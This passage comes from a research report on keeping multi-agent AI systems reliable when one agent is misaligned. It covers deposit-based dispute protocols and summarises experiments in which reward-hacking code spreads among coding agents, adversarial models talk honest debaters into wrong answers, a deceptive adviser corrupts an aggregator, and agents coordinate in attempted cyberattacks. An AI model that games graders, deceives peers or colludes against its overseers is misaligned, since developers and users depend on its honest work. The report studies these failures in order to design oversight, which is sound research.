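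*BoLD* and *Dave* prevent deliberate losses by making each party commit at the start to every intermediate state of the computation. A party that has committed to the correct sequence of states can't later misreport a step, and if it stops responding, an honest party can take over its defence. The dispute is then between two claims, regardless of who made them. This addresses the problem of a debater that deliberately loses, but it requires exactly one correct sequence of states. Two honest debaters can support the same conclusion with different arguments, so a human judge has no single correct record to check them against.

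"One honest party" also has to mean one that can afford to take part. Suppose each claim requires a deposit $B$, which the claimant loses if the claim is false, and refuting a claim costs the honest party $P$. An attacker with a budget of $T$ can make $T/B$ false claims. *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on the research forum of the blockchain project Arbitrum, gives this limit for the amount the honest party needs, including its own deposit:

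$$C\le\frac TB\,P+B$$

A low deposit lets the attacker make many false claims, while a high one is expensive for the honest party. The best deposit is $B=\sqrt{TP}$, which makes the limit $2\sqrt{TP}$. For an attacker with 3 million ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and a refutation cost of 1.3 ether, the best deposit is about 2,000 ether and the honest party needs about 4,000. The attacker spends about 750 times as much, but an honest party without 4,000 ether can't be sure of defending the truth.

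*Dave* keeps deposits low by arranging claims in small groups, in which the claims eliminate one another over several rounds. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* estimates that an attack costing a million ether would force the honest side to spend 7 ether and wait three weeks. For BoLD, it estimates 150,000 ether and one week. These figures come from a post presenting one of the competing designs, and BoLD's cost depends heavily on the size of its required deposit.

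In AI oversight, the deposit could be computing time or future reward that an agent forfeits when it loses a dispute. Even an agent that doesn't care about the loss eventually runs out of deposits, so they can limit false disputes by agents that ordinary rewards would not deter. Deposits work only if the agent can't create new copies of itself that have more to deposit.

### Delegating to a mixed crowd

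Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to work that the overseer can't divide into exact steps. In Arbital's *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, he imagines ten programs with human-level ability. One or two are helpful, and the rest may be malicious. Each starts with a budget of points that it can spend on extra computing power.

Any agent can propose an action, such as an instruction for a robot, and claim that the human would approve of it. Any other agent can challenge the claim. The two then argue, and the human decides who is right. If a challenge succeeds, the system drops the action, and the proposer pays the challenger. Otherwise, the system carries out the action and pays the proposer. The agents may also bet points on what the human will believe after hearing the argument.

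A malicious agent can waste the human's time by proposing bad actions or challenging good ones, but it loses points whenever it loses an argument. As an original example, suppose one helpful agent and nine malicious ones have 100 points each. The malicious agents start arguments with the helpful one, and the loser of each argument gives the winner 10 points.

| How often the human is right | Average number of arguments until one side runs out | Chance that the helpful agent runs out first |
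|---|---|---|
| Always | 90 | 0% |
| 75% of the time | 180 | About 1 in 59,000 |
| 50% of the time | 900 | 90% |

With a moderately reliable judge, the malicious agents eventually run out of points, although they can demand 180 decisions first. If the judge does no better than chance, the side with more points has the advantage, and here that is the malicious side. The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but malicious agents could steer arguments towards subjects the human judge tends to get wrong, as a dishonest debater can.

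Christiano calls the proposal very rough and guesses that it would work if and only if the arguments worked. Those arguments might be extremely frequent and complicated, and the human should spend almost no time on them. Debate protocols are attempts to make arguments work under these conditions. He also notes that if all the agents cared only about points, collusion would be a significant concern. The scheme relies on at least one agent that wants to help and so will challenge a harmful action even when the others offer it a share of their points to stay silent.

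### How many honest agents each design needs

The table covers only the case where exactly one agent is deviant. Its counts hold only if agents fail independently, and copies of one model may not. The last column leaves out the burden of false disputes, which every design with a referee or judge has to limit in some other way.

| Design | Agents in total | What the other agents must be like | What it secures |
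|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant implementation | 5 | Four that respond to incentives and know one another's preferences | Incentives and outcome |
| $(1,1)$-robust messages in place of a mediator | 7, or 3 with cryptography and a key directory | Self-interested, with no two colluding | Incentives and the other agents' payoffs |
| Byzantine agreement | 4 | Three that obey the protocol | One shared decision, but no incentives |
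| Peer prediction with adversaries | More than 900 | Responsive to rewards, with similar evidence | Incentives, nearly |
| Debate | 2 | One that is honest, capable and trying to win | The right verdict, if the judge can settle the last step |
| Refereed delegation | 2 | One that is honest | The correct result of an exactly specified computation |
| Refereed learning | 2 | One that is honest and makes no mistakes | A choice close to the better of two models |
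| Mixed crowd | No proven number | At least one that is helpful | Nothing proven, since it depends on the judge |

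## Experiments with one misaligned model in a group

Fault-tolerant designs assume that only a limited number of agents will deviate and that the rest will carry on as before. Researchers have tested the second assumption by putting a deceptive, cheating or faulty language model into a group and watching the others. The inserted model may change what earns a reward, persuade the other agents, or get its answer into the final result while the others stay honest. The remedy depends on which of these happens.

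### A cheat that spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions banned code written to fit particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the ban to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

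When agents running the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check had labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Teams where somebody cheats may also have had problems that invite cheating. Vaid got cleaner evidence by experimentally setting the number of accepted cheats in the record.

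| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is far above its rate when working alone. Vaid traced a similar difference in an earlier experiment to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

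The deviant therefore didn't change the incentives. The check rejected correct code from the start, so agents had to cheat to get accepted even before anyone had done so. The cheat in the record showed the other agents how to write one and that the check would accept it. Vaid finds evidence that both kinds of information led agents to cheat. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled accepted in the record than when it was labeled rejected or had no label. But many copied rejected cheats too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Agents trying only to get accepted would have had little reason to do that.

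The cheating carried over to new work. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%).

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. On one problem, when the planted honest agents said nothing, the share that cheated reached 30% three rounds after the cheat first spread. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

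Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When the record had no labels, a warning reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. But when the check had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% of those who saw the same warning and an unlabelled cheat. If an overseer let honest agents comment only on accepted work, their warnings would come too late.

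One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other settings. Vaid notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in experiments by Hu and colleagues.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that agents trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks learned to exploit the automatic grader. Even agents based on small models then led stronger models to do the same. In systems that choose which agent gets a task, the cheating agents got more of the tasks. If an agent's reward depends on how much work it gets, it gives up more reward by staying honest once a cheating agent has joined the group.

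### Whether the honest agents change their minds

Other experiments use a procedure called multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Despite the name, it has no judge who picks a winner and no zero-sum reward, so the theorems about debate don't apply to it.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran such debates with three agents and five rounds. They told the adversary to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it confidently. The table shows how agents based on Llama-3.1-70B did on hard mathematics problems with different third agents.

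| Third agent | Share of honest agents' first changes of answer that ended in a wrong answer | Honest agents' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 89% | 42% |
| Honest model from another family | 35% | 71% |
| The same outside model, arguing for a wrong answer | 90% | 22% |

Most of the changes that three honest copies of Llama made were already for the worse, so the adversary hardly affected that share. The adversary still cut final accuracy by 20 percentage points. The gain from an honest outsider is harder to judge, because the outsider was a different model and the 71% probably includes its own answers.

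Nilayam and colleagues also tested whether adding an honest model from another family protects a group that already contains an adversary. They took the questions that all the honest agents first answered correctly, and counted how often at least one of those agents ended up wrong. With three honest Llamas, this happened on 13.6% of questions. The rate rose to 30.8% when one Llama was adversarial, then fell to 6.1% when an honest model from another family replaced one of the two remaining honest Llamas. The replacement is itself counted among the honest agents here, so part of the improvement may come from it keeping its own correct answers rather than from it helping the last honest Llama. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, an adversarial copy made almost no difference to the rate (9.1% against 8.7%).

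Persuasion seems to matter less in a larger group. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five debating agents and an orchestrator, another model that hands out the task and writes the final answer. In the main tests, all were GPT-4o. The table shows how often the final answer went from right to wrong on factual questions when some of the five agents were deviant.

| Deviant agents out of five | Instructed to support one shared wrong answer | Each choosing its own wrong answer |
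|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% |

A lone deviant has nobody to collude with, so the two figures in the first row describe nearly the same situation. The gap between them suggests that these numbers are rough. They are consistent with 8 wrong answers out of 54 and 4 out of 53.

Across the configurations tested, at most 3.26% of honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The deviant agents mostly produced wrong final answers by influencing the orchestrator, but the 3.26% figure may understate their effect on the honest agents. In one example, two honest agents first gave the correct answer, then called the question inconclusive or ambiguous after reading the responses of three colluding agents. Neither adopted the false answer, but they stopped opposing it, and the orchestrator chose it. With three colluding agents,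 the final answer went wrong on 28.3% of questions for GPT-4o, compared with 6.9% for the newer GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

Researchers also need to know how often models change their answers without social influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents reconsider questions on which they disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer without seeing anyone else's. Of the answers that stayed the same in this test, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer once the agents saw their peers' positions, and some of those changes were corrections. Counting every change as persuasion would therefore attribute to the misaligned model many changes that would have happened without it.

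An agent can lead others astray without being hostile. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed stronger and weaker models, all trying to answer correctly. On a general-knowledge test, debate lowered the majority-vote accuracy of three Llama-3.1-8B agents from 61.6% to 57.8%. When a weaker Mistral model replaced one of them, accuracy fell about twice as much, from 51.8% to 43.6%. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers in response to a peer's reasoning and favoured agreement over challenging a flaw. These are small, older models, but the result means that testing each member for honesty would not be enough to protect the group.

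### When the deviant's answer reaches the output

Some systems pass work from one model to the next, so a misaligned model can spoil the result without getting any other model to change its answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studied a mixture of agents with seven models in three layers. Three models respond to the question, three more read those responses and write new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the responses it receives.

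In the study's most severe case, the agents answered multiple-choice questions about a long passage. Each of the six advisers saw only part of the passage, and the aggregator saw none of it. With honest advisers, the aggregator answered 92.8% of questions correctly, compared with 37.9% without advice. One deceptive adviser in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%, so one agent in seven removed nearly all the benefit of the other five advisers. On a test of open-ended answers, a different mixture of agents beat a reference model 49.2% of the time when all were honest and 37.9% of the time when one was deceptive.

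The advisers did worse against deception when they held different parts of the evidence, because fewer of them could contradict a false claim from their own knowledge. Dividing the evidence this way violates Eliaz's assumption that every agent knows everything relevant, but it is also when an overseer gains most from having several agents.

Larger aggregators resisted deception better, although a 405-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than one with 70 billion. Wolf and colleagues also tried defences that need no answer key, inspired partly by the election of the Doge of Venice, which alternated secret votes with random draws so that no family could control the outcome. The defences recovered most of the lost performance. They change how answers move through the system, but give the deceptive agent no reason to become honest.

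How the team is arranged also matters. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages.

| Structure | How agents communicate | Average fall in performance |
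|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A senior agent sits above others that talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat | Every agent talks to every other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's result to the senior agent seeing several versions of the same answer. If they are right, the protection comes from having more than one agent do the same work, and a hierarchy that gave each task to a single agent would lose it. The faulty agent's job also differed between systems. In the linear systems it wrote the code, but in one of the hierarchical systems it was one of two debaters under a judge.

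Performance fell most on code, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% on translation, where a small error does less harm. It helped to tell every agent to challenge the messages it received, and to add an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Together, these repairs recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems. The inspector was honest in these tests, but a deviant inspector could have altered every message it handled, much as the orchestrator could in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. When that orchestrator was deviant and all five debaters were honest, the final answer was wrong every time.

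Majority voting removes the need to trust an aggregator, but it ignores lone dissenters even when they are right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) ran debates among three different models on six benchmarks. When the models split, the minority had the correct answer about a quarter of the time. The paper then trained a small classifier, not a language model, to recognise such cases from the debate record, and 81.2% of the classifier's decisions to overturn a majority were right. However, all three models were trying to be correct, and a deviant model that learned what justified dissent looks like could try to imitate it.

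### What unpaid agents can show about honesty proofs

Most agents in these experiments had fixed weights and earned no reward for their answers, so a model copying a liar does not refute a theorem about honesty incentives. Vaid's automatic check accepted cheats and rejected correct code, so it would have failed every honesty condition even in a group without a misaligned model.

The experiments bear on the theorems' shared assumption that every agent except the deviant either follows the rules or chooses its best reply. An agent that copies a cheat after seeing a reviewer reject that cheat appears to do neither. A designer who plans for one arbitrary agent among five may therefore soon have three.

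These experiments also measure outcome robustness directly, for one method of combining answers at a time. The same deviating agent can be harmless under one method and ruinous under another, even when the agents' incentives are the same.

Researchers have still largely not tested whether incentives keep the other agents honest when one is dishonest. To do so, they would have to reward agents under a rule with a proven incentive guarantee, hold one agent's dishonest behaviour fixed, and train the others on their rewards to see whether they stay honest. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of peer-prediction scores for honest and deceptive answers comes closest, but the honest agents could not search for a lie that scored higher. These group experiments also gave agents no reason to misreport as a correction. Most answers were either right or wrong, so an agent could not offset another's exaggeration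 by adjusting its own number.

### Why one deviant may be the wrong count

In all of these studies, the researchers choose in advance how many agents will deviate. In practice the agents may be copies of one model, so whatever makes one misbehave can affect all of them at once. Anderson's (2026) review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses recent cases in which AI agents took part in real or attempted cyberattacks. In one, agents that were supposed to work independently began to coordinate, and some gave their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

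Anderson concludes that when one copy goes wrong because of something in its situation, other copies are likely to follow, even if none of them has a lasting hidden goal. The evidence is incomplete, and the agents may have been unusually easy to influence because they probably found one another only after they had started looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's networks show roughly how fast the number of cheating agents can change. At the 30% rate, about 57 of the 191 live agents in a network cheated, or 58 of all 256 agents including the planted one. This was still within the limit of 85 faults that Byzantine agreement among 256 agents tolerates, but the network had begun with a single cheat, and the number had risen in every round.

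Using different models avoids identical copies but not shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' answers are after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected from independent models. Two independent models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly agree 82% of the time. If they agree 91% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that $\kappa$ rises with capability, even between models from different developers. They also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, after controlling for accuracy. A deviant from the judge's own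 family could therefore start with an advantage.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. The rate was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models.

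For a panel of judges, shared errors reduce the number of votes that carry separate information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this number for $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, adding more judges can't raise the number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The task makes models look somewhat worse than they are, because people often disagree about the answers and Kohli counted any answer that differed from the majority of 100 people as an error. But human annotators had 5.79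 effective votes on the same task.

Correlated faults weaken any guarantee that allows a fixed number of faulty agents. The table below, calculated for this report, assumes that each agent has a 5% chance of being faulty and that the protocol works only if more than two thirds of the agents are sound, as in Byzantine agreement. In the middle column, a shared cause makes the agents all sound or all faulty often enough to produce a correlation of 0.39, the value Kohli measured for errors.

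| Agents | Faults tolerated | Chance of too many faults if independent | With a correlation of 0.39 | Identical copies with identical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 5% |

If faults are independent, going from four agents to 13 makes failure about 49 times less likely. With the shared cause, the risk falls by less than a third, and with identical copies it doesn't fall. The theorem about tolerating four faults still holds, but when faults are correlated, the overseer has much less reason to believe that there will be no more than four.

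Designs that need only one honest agent, such as debate and refereed delegation, fail when all the agents are bad together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that check the same false claim. If they wrongly accept it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the chance that both accept it is

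$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each err 10% of the time, the chance that both err on the same case is 1% with independent errors and 4.2% with a correlation ($\rho$) of 0.36 between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using probes that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. For models of different families it was 0.26, which would lower the chance to 3.3%.

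In their data, pairing models from different families helped even less. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another kind of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than family. Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a model from a different family is still sensible for faults that a family shares, but not if it means using a much less accurate monitor.

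Correlations between pairs of models can also hide how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, shows that if all the models are wrong on a share $\beta$ of questions, no rule for choosing among their answers can be right on more than $1-\beta$. On open-ended mathematics and code, estimates based on pairs understated $\beta$ by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, $\beta$ was close to zero, perhaps because with enough models at least one will hit on the right option. Software reviews are open-ended, so multiple-choice tests may make an overseer too confident in a panel.

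All these correlations concern mistakes by models that were trying to answer correctly. None of the studies measured how often two models share a hidden goal or lie about the same things, so using 0.39 for deliberate deviation is a guess. The true figure could be lower for models trained separately and close to 1 for copies of one model.

An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so they pass the check just as two correct models would.
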